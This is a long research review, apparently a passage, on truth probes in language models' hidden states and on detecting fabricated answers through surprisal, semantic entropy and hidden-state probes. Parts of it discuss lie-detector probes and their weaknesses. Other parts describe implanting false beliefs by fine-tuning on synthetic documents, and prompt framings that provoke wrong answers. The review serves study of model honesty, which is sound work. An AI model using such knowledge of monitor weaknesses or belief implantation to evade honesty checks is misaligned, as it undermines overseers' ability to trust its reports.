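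In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, so they had not just learned about numbers. Nor had they just learned to detect impossibility. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is false in every possible world, but a false translation could have been true, since the Spanish word "silla", which means "chair", could have meant "neighbour". A probe that detected only impossibility would pick out the false comparisons but not the false translations, and these probes picked out both. They might still have scored impossible statements lower than other false ones, but Marks and Tegmark did not test this.

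They also checked whether the direction, θ, affects what a model writes. They showed each model a statement, asked for the label TRUE or FALSE, and added θ to the hidden states of false statements. They scored each response as the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect is the fraction of the gap between the average scores of false and true statements that adding θ closes, so an effect of 1 would mean that false statements score as high, on average, as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the effect was 0.85 when θ came from statements about cities and their negations. A direction from logistic regression, trained on the same statements, had an effect of only 0.33.

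Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that representing truth helps a language model predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They trained a one-layer model on artificial text with this property. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, its hidden states came to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions of later words. If real models acquire truth directions in this way, the directions may partly reflect which claims appear in the same kinds of text. A model could then represent a falsehood as true if reliable sources often repeat it.

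### Probable text can be false

In many collections of statements, the true ones are also more probable, so a truth probe could be measuring surprisal. Marks and Tegmark tested for this with negated statements, where the relationship reverses. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. The table shows how strongly truth correlated with the log-probability that the largest model gave each statement.

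| Statements | Correlation of truth with log-probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Negated Spanish words | −0.89 |

As a further control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 pieces of text that made no factual claim. The probes learned to distinguish texts ending in the token that a LLaMA model ranked most likely from texts ending in the token it ranked 100th. When tested on truth, these probes did well on the Spanish words, where true statements are probable. They did worse than guessing on some other collections, especially those where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models represent something about truth beyond the probability of the text.

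A recheck in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports the original probe results. The paper trained classifiers on the wording of the statements alone, without hidden states. A classifier trained on cities and negated cities scored 0.50 (chance) on negated Spanish words, where the original probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 in the two larger models.

However, the control rules out text probability but not plausibility. "Paris is not in France" is fairly probable as text, but nobody who knows where Paris is would find it plausible. Negation reverses the relationship between truth and surprisal, but not the one between truth and plausibility. In all four collections, an informed reader would find the true statements plausible and the false ones implausible. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from related properties such as "commonly believed".

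One of their results also suggests that truth and text probability overlap somewhat. The direction they calculated from likely and unlikely text was a poor guide to truth, but adding it to the 13-billion-parameter model's hidden states still pushed the model from FALSE towards TRUE, with an effect of 0.70. They could not fully explain this, but part of the reason may be that they tested it on the Spanish words, where truth and probability almost coincide.

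### "True and commonly believed"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) raised the strongest doubts about truth probes, a few months before *The Geometry of Truth*. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes and trained them on hidden states from a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes were 69% to 97% accurate on subjects left out of training, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated scientific facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts to only 53% to 60%.

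They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It searches for a probe whose scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as probabilities should. The resulting probes were between 50% and 57% accurate. Most only detected which of the two sentences contained a negation.

Later work has largely answered the objection about negation. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities together with their negations, and those probes also worked on negated statements about Spanish words. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) helps explain the earlier failures. It separates a direction that reverses for negated sentences from a general one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction was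 stronger. A probe on an early layer will therefore mostly reflect whether a sentence contains a negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection is harder to answer. Researchers can label a statement only if they are sure whether it is true, so they choose statements that hardly anyone disputes. Among these statements, many other properties coincide with truth, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community", so a probe for any of them would score almost perfectly. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would also reject the claim that the platypus is venomous if few people had heard it, as a signal for implausibility would.

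Removing the labels doesn't help, because the other properties are just as consistent as truth. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

This consistency test rules out some properties, but it cannot single out truth. For example, if P is "commonly believed", a probe for "true and commonly believed" passes the test perfectly.

Levinstein and Herrmann add that an accurate probe need not reveal what a model treats as true. They compare using such a probe to predicting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions contain information from the uncle, but they are not his opinion, because he does not act on them. Marks and Tegmark partly answer this objection by showing that changing the hidden states along θ changes the model's answers. But changing them along a direction for "commonly believed" could have the same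 effect.

More recent results have not removed these doubts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that probes often track concepts that only happen to correlate with truth. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and Africa (2026) tested four lie-detection methods, two of them based on hidden states, and concluded that none can support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

### When the wording is unfamiliar

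A true statement can also be unfamiliar because of its wording or its subject. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of wording. They altered statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, negation, the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine translation into French and Spanish. They then tested how well the hidden states of ten models still separated true statements from false ones.

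They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token in bits, so an average of 5 bits gives a perplexity of 32. They trained and tested each probe on statements altered in the same way, so a drop in its score means that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the hidden states. A probe trained only on the original wording could have failed only because the alteration had moved the truth direction.

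On simple statements in their original wording, probes for Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell further the more typing errors, punctuation and Yoda's word order raised perplexity. It fell about as fast for questions the model normally answered correctly as for the full set. As perplexity rose, AUROC fell the most for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model compared, and very little for Gemma 3 4B.

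Perplexity does not explain all of this. Translation reduced the separation sharply without measurably raising perplexity, while negation changed neither. Surprisal is therefore an unreliable guide to when a truth signal will fail. Some of the loss may also be expected, since a typing error in a city's name can remove the information a model needs to recall where the city is. Haller and colleagues changed the wording of statements, not their plausibility. Their result shows that truth signals depend on familiar wording, but an implausible claim in familiar wording might not weaken them at all.

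One of their collections, TruthfulQA, consists of questions about common misconceptions, so many of its false answers are ones that people believe. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B separated these true and false answers too, with an AUROC of at least 0.75 before any alteration. This is better evidence against the "commonly believed" explanation than the statements about cities are. But the probes were trained on answers from the same collection, so they could have learned differences in how its true and false answers are phrased.

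### Towns that do not exist

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of statement to separate familiarity from truth in 21 models. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" contradicts nothing that anyone knows, because neither place exists. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" isn't true of the real world either, but it is familiar from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

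They estimated familiarity from the probability that the models gave to the last thing named in each statement, such as the country. On average, true statements ranked highest, followed by false statements about real things, then fictional statements, then invented ones. Falsehoods therefore looked more familiar than statements that were neither true nor false. A model can give a sentence high surprisal just because the names in it weren't in the training data.

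Dies and colleagues then tested whether treating such statements as true would disturb a model's judgement of real facts. They placed 100 fictional or invented statements in a prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was correct. The table shows the median share, across models, of previously accepted true statements that a model no longer accepted.

| Statements in the prompt | Locations of cities | Definitions of words |
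|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

They ran a parallel test on hidden states using a probe that can represent true, false and neither as separate directions, taken from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025). They relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and measured what share of the statements that were actually true it rejected. The median was below 2% for cities and below 8% for words.

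The two tests measure different things, so together they don't establish that the models' internal sense of truth stays steady while their answers waver. A model that has just read 100 statements about nonexistent towns may answer the next question as if it were about a made-up world. The retrained probe doesn't have this problem, but retraining can adjust thousands of its weights to fit the new labels. Its low figures therefore show mainly that a single probe can accept both real truths and made-up statements while rejecting falsehoods. The results from prompts do show that familiarity matters, because invented statements disrupted the models' answers more than fictional ones did.

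### Training a model on falsehoods

Researchers can train a model on false claims of varying plausibility instead of looking for statements that are false but plausible. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with 24 claims, including those about the golfer and the bees. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them along with ordinary web text. They sorted the claims into four groups.

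- Some concerned events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group.
- Others concerned earlier events and contradicted the training data but not basic knowledge, such as the golfer's decision.
- "Subtle" claims were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- "Egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

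Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. After the model's extra training, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. By this measure, the model represents falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge differently from plausible ones.

The same probe gave similar results when the researchers put a persuasive version of the claim in the model's instructions without changing its weights. But models given only these instructions often stopped asserting the claim when challenged, while the retrained models mostly kept asserting it. A truth probe can thus respond to a claim in the text a model is given, even if the model stops asserting that claim when challenged.

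In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any single direction that could expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The implanted truths made it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting traces of the extra training. The probe still identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This method therefore could not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from truths.

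This does not show that impossible claims produce a distinct pattern, because the four groups differ in plausibility and the egregious group mixes several kinds of claim. Honeybees breaking the sound barrier is physically impossible, and 2 + 2 giving different results in different places is closer to inconceivable. But the group also includes a third main island of New Zealand and professional bakers recommending an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes, which are false but don't break any law of nature.

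The model's probabilities before training predicted how well training would instill a false claim. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions about each topic and recorded the log-probability of the false answer. That log-probability explained close to 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were weaker predictors, which fits the inconsistent answers Kauf and colleagues got from direct questions. The 60% figure is rough because it comes from only 24 claims.

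### What a truth probe picks up

To examine what their stricter kind of probe had learned, Slocum and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They read through the 20 features most closely aligned with the probe, positively or negatively.

As one would hope, features for false geographical claims and conspiracy theories pointed away from truth. So did a feature for hypothetical questions that defy physics, such as how much helium would make an elephant float away. Features for what is normal, traditional or cautious pointed towards truth. Although the probe's only labels were "true" and "false", the direction it found partly measured how ordinary a claim sounded.

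Slocum and colleagues suspect this comes from their documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. If so, other truth probes may not share the problem. It is still an example of what Levinstein and Herrmann warned about, a probe picking up whatever coincides with truth in its training examples. The feature for physics-defying questions is the closest this work comes to linking truth with impossibility, but it is one feature in one model, and the researchers interpreted it by reading examples.

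A probe may rely most on information other than the truth direction when a model does not know the answer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a single truth direction with a full linear probe in small language models. The single direction fell further behind the full probe as the share of facts the model could not produce grew. The full probe must have used other information in the hidden states. That information could be plausibility, but the comparison does not identify it.

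### Impossible against improbable

None of the experiments by Marks and Tegmark, Haller, Dies or Slocum compares a truth direction's results on impossible and improbable claims. The sentences that Lepori and colleagues used to build their vectors cannot be used for this comparison without changes, because a sentence like "Someone chilled a drink using snow" doesn't say who did it or when, so there is no fact to check it against. Truth probes need claims such as "Surat is in India", which are true or false but rarely concern the boundary between possible and impossible.

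A direct test could use three kinds of claim that people find equally hard to believe: surprising truths, falsehoods that could have been true, and impossibilities, which are always false. A truth direction should separate the surprising truths from the other two kinds, an impossibility direction should separate only the impossibilities, and a plausibility direction should separate none of them. Researchers would also have to confirm that the model has learned the surprising truths, since a truth direction could otherwise fail because the model lacks that knowledge.

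The grammar vectors in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* passed a similar check with implausible sentences. If a truth direction worked equally well on surprising truths, it would be much harder to explain as a measure of plausibility.

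## Could an implausibility signal detect fabrication?

An implausibility signal would catch some fabrications but probably miss most. When a language model invents a citation, a birthday or a court case, the invention is usually plausible. The detectors that work best use other signs, such as answers that change when the question is repeated, or patterns in the model's hidden states that accompany invented names and dates.

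### Why inventions sound plausible

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. A detector of impossible claims would have accepted all three dates and flagged only something like 31 February. When the team asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different incorrect title that sounded like computer science.

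Fabrications can fool experts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases they believed were real.

Kalai and colleagues explain these errors using what amounts to a cut-off on surprisal. Suppose there are V true statements and E false ones that sound plausible. Count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, which means a surprisal below log₂ E bits. Now apply this rule to a mixture of half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones, and let m be the share it gets wrong. They prove that the chance of a base model generating a false statement is at least

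2m − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements passing the cut-off and their total probability in the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small.

For example, there are 365 possible statements of someone's birthday, one true and 364 false. If the training text never mentions the date, the model can do no better than give each statement a probability of 1/365, or about 8.5 bits of surprisal. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes m = 1/2. With δ = 0, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a model that picks a date at random is wrong 99.7% of the time. Surprisal cannot reveal the error because it is the same for the true date and the false ones.

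A model may learn little from a single mention of a fact in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for that answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average. They propose penalizing wrong answers and telling models the penalty. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the same guess loses 8 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

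Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so by their definition an implausibility detector would find none at all. Real models also produce impossible claims, but catching those would do little for a detector's overall score. Suppose a share r of fabrications is impossible, and a perfect detector flags all of these and nothing else. A randomly chosen fabrication then outscores a randomly chosen true claim with probability r. Otherwise the two tie, which counts as half:

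AUROC = r + (1 − r)/2 = 0.5 + r/2

If one fabrication in twenty were impossible, a detector that flagged every impossible claim and nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.525 for detecting fabrications, barely better than guessing, even though every claim it flagged would be fabricated. One in twenty is only an illustration, because Kalai and colleagues did not count how many fabrications are impossible.

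### Confident errors

Surprisal could still be useful if models gave low probabilities to claims they made up, whether or not those claims were possible. They often do, but not reliably. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gives with high probability even though it can answer the question correctly.

The experiment used trivia questions that a model had answered correctly in repeated attempts, and added an introduction before each one. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains spelling mistakes, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test and are advised to guess rather than leave a blank. With these introductions, the models got some of the questions wrong.

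Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways, the simplest being the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. In the base version of Mistral 7B, about a fifth of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, which is at most 1 bit of surprisal. In the version tuned to follow instructions, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9, or at most 0.15 bits, so a filter that looked for surprising words would have missed both groups.

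The confident errors also recurred more often than chance would predict. For the tuned Mistral on one set of questions, 36% of confident errors occurred with both introductions, compared with 8% for same-sized random sets of wrong answers. Errors were about as confident in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as in the 9-billion-parameter version.

These percentages do not show how common confident errors are in ordinary use, because Simhi and colleagues chose introductions that provoke mistakes and left out questions that the models could not answer. They do show that low surprisal does not guarantee a correct answer. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes the same objection to surprise-based detectors in general. These detectors rely on invented content differing statistically from ordinary text or from the context, but a model can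 produce a bad explanation with high confidence.

### Asking the same question again

A model with no basis for an answer may give a different one each time it is asked. A chatbot asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D. Both answers are plausible to anyone but a specialist, so the only sign of a problem is that they differ.

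Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group the answers that imply one another, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and semantic entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

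If all ten answers mean the same thing, semantic entropy is 0 bits, even if their wording varies. If the answers split five, three and two among three meanings, it is about 1.5 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web search questions and maths problems. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a probe on the final hidden state scored 0.687.

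The method has little to do with plausibility. It would flag a model that alternates between two sensible dates, but not one that gives the same absurd answer ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say that it does not help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text. It can also give a false alarm when answers differ only in detail, as it did in one case where some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998".

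*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a variant that uses surprisal and takes less compute. It samples several answers, counts how often each word appears in them, and gives rare words a high surprisal. If nine answers give 1987 and one gives 1992, "1992" will have the higher surprisal. This method relies on the assumption that invented content has unusual word patterns compared with typical answers to similar questions. It measures how unusual a word is compared with the model's other answers, and uses no information about whether the event could have happened.

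### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Hidden states can show whether a model has learned facts about a named entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about named basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to break down the hidden state at the end of each name into features. They scored each feature by taking the share of known names on which it was active and subtracting the share of unknown names on which it was active, or the reverse.

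The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The second feature seems to respond to names the model does not recognize. It does not detect impossibility, because a film called *20 Angry Men* is possible.

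Ferrando and colleagues also tested how changing the features affected the chat versions of the models. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Without any change, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the feature for known names. Some fabrications may therefore begin when a model treats an unfamiliar name as a familiar one. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

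A fabrication detector based on familiarity features would produce both false positives and false negatives. The features for unknown names were more active on 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, so the detector would flag those songs as invented. It would also miss a false statement about a famous person, since the name is familiar and only the claim is wrong.

### Flagging inventions during writing

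Long answers are harder to check because they mix true details with invented ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token as a model writes it. They had models write long, detailed answers about people, science, court cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. The probes learned from these labels to detect unsupported details, using a hidden state near the end of the network. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens.

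A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, while a LoRA probe also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model, which improves detection but can alter what the model writes. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The medical questions were new to the probes, while the other two columns use the types of question the probes were trained on.

| Detector | What it reads | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia |
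|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | surprisal of the tokens written | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | spread of the next-token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | disagreement between repeated answers | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | hidden states | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | hidden states of the adapted model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Surprisal works fairly well on trivia, where a question has one short answer. It does worse on long answers, probably because many different true details could come next. A biography could mention a person's school, a prize or a sister, so even a correct detail can have high surprisal. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), but both kinds of probe did much better than entropy on long answers.

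When a LoRA probe in one model was applied to text written by a different model, its AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. The probe cannot have detected the writing model's uncertainty, so it must have responded to something in the text, such as an unfamiliar name, a detail that conflicts with what the reading model has learned, or a style associated with invention. It may have detected implausibility in general, but the result would also fit if it detected only unfamiliarity.

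The labels make it a serious possibility that a probe detects unfamiliarity rather than fabrication. Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as invented if a web search contradicted it or found too little information about it. A real but obscure person could therefore be labelled as invented, and a probe trained on such labels would learn to flag obscurity. In a check using Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

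The probes also target names, dates and similar details, but many errors are in how these details are related. If a model credits a real chemist with a real prize that went to someone else, neither name is invented. The probes may detect more than invented names, since the labels sometimes covered longer phrases of this kind and the probes scored an AUROC of about 0.87 on wrong answers to maths problems. Still, Obeso and colleagues list such relational errors as the main limitation of their approach.

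For other systems, a fabrication is anything that a given document does not support. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, trained probes on answers that LLaMA-2 7B gave about short passages, including answers to questions that the passages did not answer. An answer could be true of the world and still count as a hallucination because the passage did not contain it, so plausibility does not indicate whether an answer has this kind of error. The probes were fast, taking under 7 milliseconds per answer, compared with over 4 seconds to generate the answer.

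### What do hidden states add?

One result seems to show that hidden states contain much more information about errors than a model's probabilities do. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a direction in almost the same way as a modal difference vector, but from the right and wrong answers to 50 questions. On 1,999 pairs of a science question and a possible answer, with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the log-probability of the answer.

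These figures do not establish that hidden states are the better source, because log-probability was a weak baseline here. Armstrong and colleagues scored each option separately by its average log-probability per token, so the four options never appeared together in the model's input. By this measure, the five models answered only 35% to 48% of the science questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, which left plenty of room for a direction fitted to 50 labelled questions to do better.

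TruthfulQA, the collection of questions about common misconceptions, is a special case. Its wrong answers are things people often say, so a model's probabilities tend to favour them. A direction built from the collection's own questions raised accuracy from 29–40% to 72–81%. As with Haller's probes, the direction may also partly reflect how the answers are phrased.

Other details of the study give reason to doubt that this method would detect fabrications. The "wrong answers" in its detection test were wrong options from a multiple-choice exam, not text the model had written. When the team used the direction to choose among a model's own answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for taking the model's first choice. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a text, the direction was 11 to 27 percentage points less accurate than log-probability.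 This suggests that a direction for correct answers is not the same as a measure of plausibility, at least in the three small models tested.

Simple technical mistakes can also easily lead people to underestimate output scores. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a software library that asks a model whether its answer is true and then reads the probability of the word "True". At that point, Qwen3 models wrote the option's label instead of the word. On 500 trivia questions, the library's score was no better than chance (−0.01 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect). Moving the reading to the right place raised it to 0.76.

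Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that hidden states add little to a strong baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several signals from a model's output, then measured how much hidden states improved on them. In detecting nonexistent security identifiers, a clear case of fabrication, hidden states raised AUROC by 0.0016 in a Qwen model and 0.0040 in a Llama model. They helped more with detecting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, raising AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060.

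Hidden states alone detected invented identifiers better than they detected wrong multiple-choice answers. Adding them to the other signals gave only a tiny gain on identifiers because those signals left almost no room for improvement. For the Qwen model, knowing only which identifier it had written gave an AUROC of 0.98. Where a complete list of real identifiers exists, it is even simpler to look the identifier up.

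*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used even simpler baselines, based on features of the question such as its subject and difficulty category. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether answers were correct only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these baselines, and 2.5 points less accurately on questions about obscure subjects. Both differences are within the noise. The hidden states did show whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper's explanation is that the model itself produces the refusal, so something inside it must determine the refusal, but whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent that.

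These results are less at odds with Obeso's than they first appear. Obeso's probes learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the output scores in the same table used no labels, so the probes' lead may come partly from the labels. Long answers also pose a different problem from exam questions, because a detector has to find the wrong detail among many right ones. The newer papers do not test that.

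However, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that simple linear models, trained on a language model's hidden states and a few dozen known values, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The result shows that hidden states can contain facts that a model fails to write down, but not that they reveal which written claims are false.

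### How many flags would be right?

A detector with good scores can still raise mostly false alarms if fabrications are rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 20 are fabricated, and a detector catches 80% of the fabrications but wrongly flags 10% of the true claims. It would flag 16 fabricated claims and 98 true ones.

| | Fabricated | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
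| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags are right, or 14%. In general, if b is the share of claims that are fabricated, c the share of fabrications caught and f the share of true claims wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are right is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

This hypothetical detector is slightly better than the best one in Obeso's tests, a LoRA probe. On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe caught 72% of unsupported details while wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones. If 20 of 1,000 claims were fabricated, about 13% of the probe's flags would be right. Surprisal caught 30% at the same false alarm rate, so about 6% of its flags (6 of 104) would be right.

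Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few fabrications. If the detector in the example caught all 20 fabrications, the share of correct flags would rise only from 14% to 17%. If it still caught 80% but wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the true claims, half of its flags would be correct.

The same detector is much more useful where errors are common. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were fabricated, it would raise 240 flags, and 160 of them (67%) would be correct. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop the model when it seemed to be inventing an answer, and the remaining answers were more accurate. But reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they judge the probes not yet reliable enough for practical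 use.

### Contradictions, fiction and surprising truths

An implausibility signal would be most useful for detecting fabrications that contradict themselves or the laws of nature. A model might describe a walk from London to New York, report a living patient with a body temperature of 60°C, or write that a chemist born in 1931 completed a doctorate in 1928. A reader can tell that these claims are wrong without looking up the patient or the chemist.

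An implausibility signal could also catch impossible claims that the other detectors miss, because a claim's impossibility doesn't depend on how often or how confidently the model makes it. Semantic entropy misses an error that the model repeats every time, and surprisal misses one that it makes with confidence. A familiarity feature would miss an impossible claim if every name in it was well known.

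The modal difference vectors are the obvious candidates for detecting fabrication, but Lepori and colleagues tested them on sentences that researchers had written to be possible or impossible. Those tests, which included physical and biological impossibilities, provide little evidence about a model's own inventions. Contradictory dates are a different problem, because each date is ordinary and the contradiction appears only when one is subtracted from the other. The dates may also be paragraphs apart. A program that extracts and compares dates might detect these contradictions more reliably than any direction in the hidden states.

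Using the vectors on single claims would also require a cut-off that works across subjects and styles. Obeso and colleagues have published their labelled answers, so a first test would take fairly little work. A researcher could project each answer's sentences onto the vectors and check whether sentences with invented details score as less possible. It would help to mark the impossible inventions first and score them separately, because most inventions are plausible.

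Output probabilities would be a poor substitute for the vectors in detecting fabrication. Fabrications tend to stay on topic, and words related to the topic have lower surprisal even when they make the claim impossible.

Any such signal would raise false alarms on text that is not meant literally. A fairy tale can describe a flame cooling a glass of water without misleading anyone. "The White House denied the report" breaks a selectional restriction if "the White House" means the building, but the phrase is so common that the signal is unlikely to flag it. The signal is more likely to flag a new metaphor, which has no common use. A true sentence can also mention an impossible event to reject it, as in "No freezer can bake a cake". The detector would have to distinguish what a text asserts from what it only describes.

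Surprising truths are a more serious problem, because readers often want them most. A signal that matched human judgments of possibility could wrongly flag the claims that some platypuses are venomous or that Randy Gardner went 11 days without sleep.

False alarms could outnumber correct flags even if the signal flags few true claims. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are fabricated, and that one of the 20 is impossible. If the signal flags the impossible claim, but also flags 2% of the true claims because they are figurative, fictional or surprising, only one of about 21 flags is correct.
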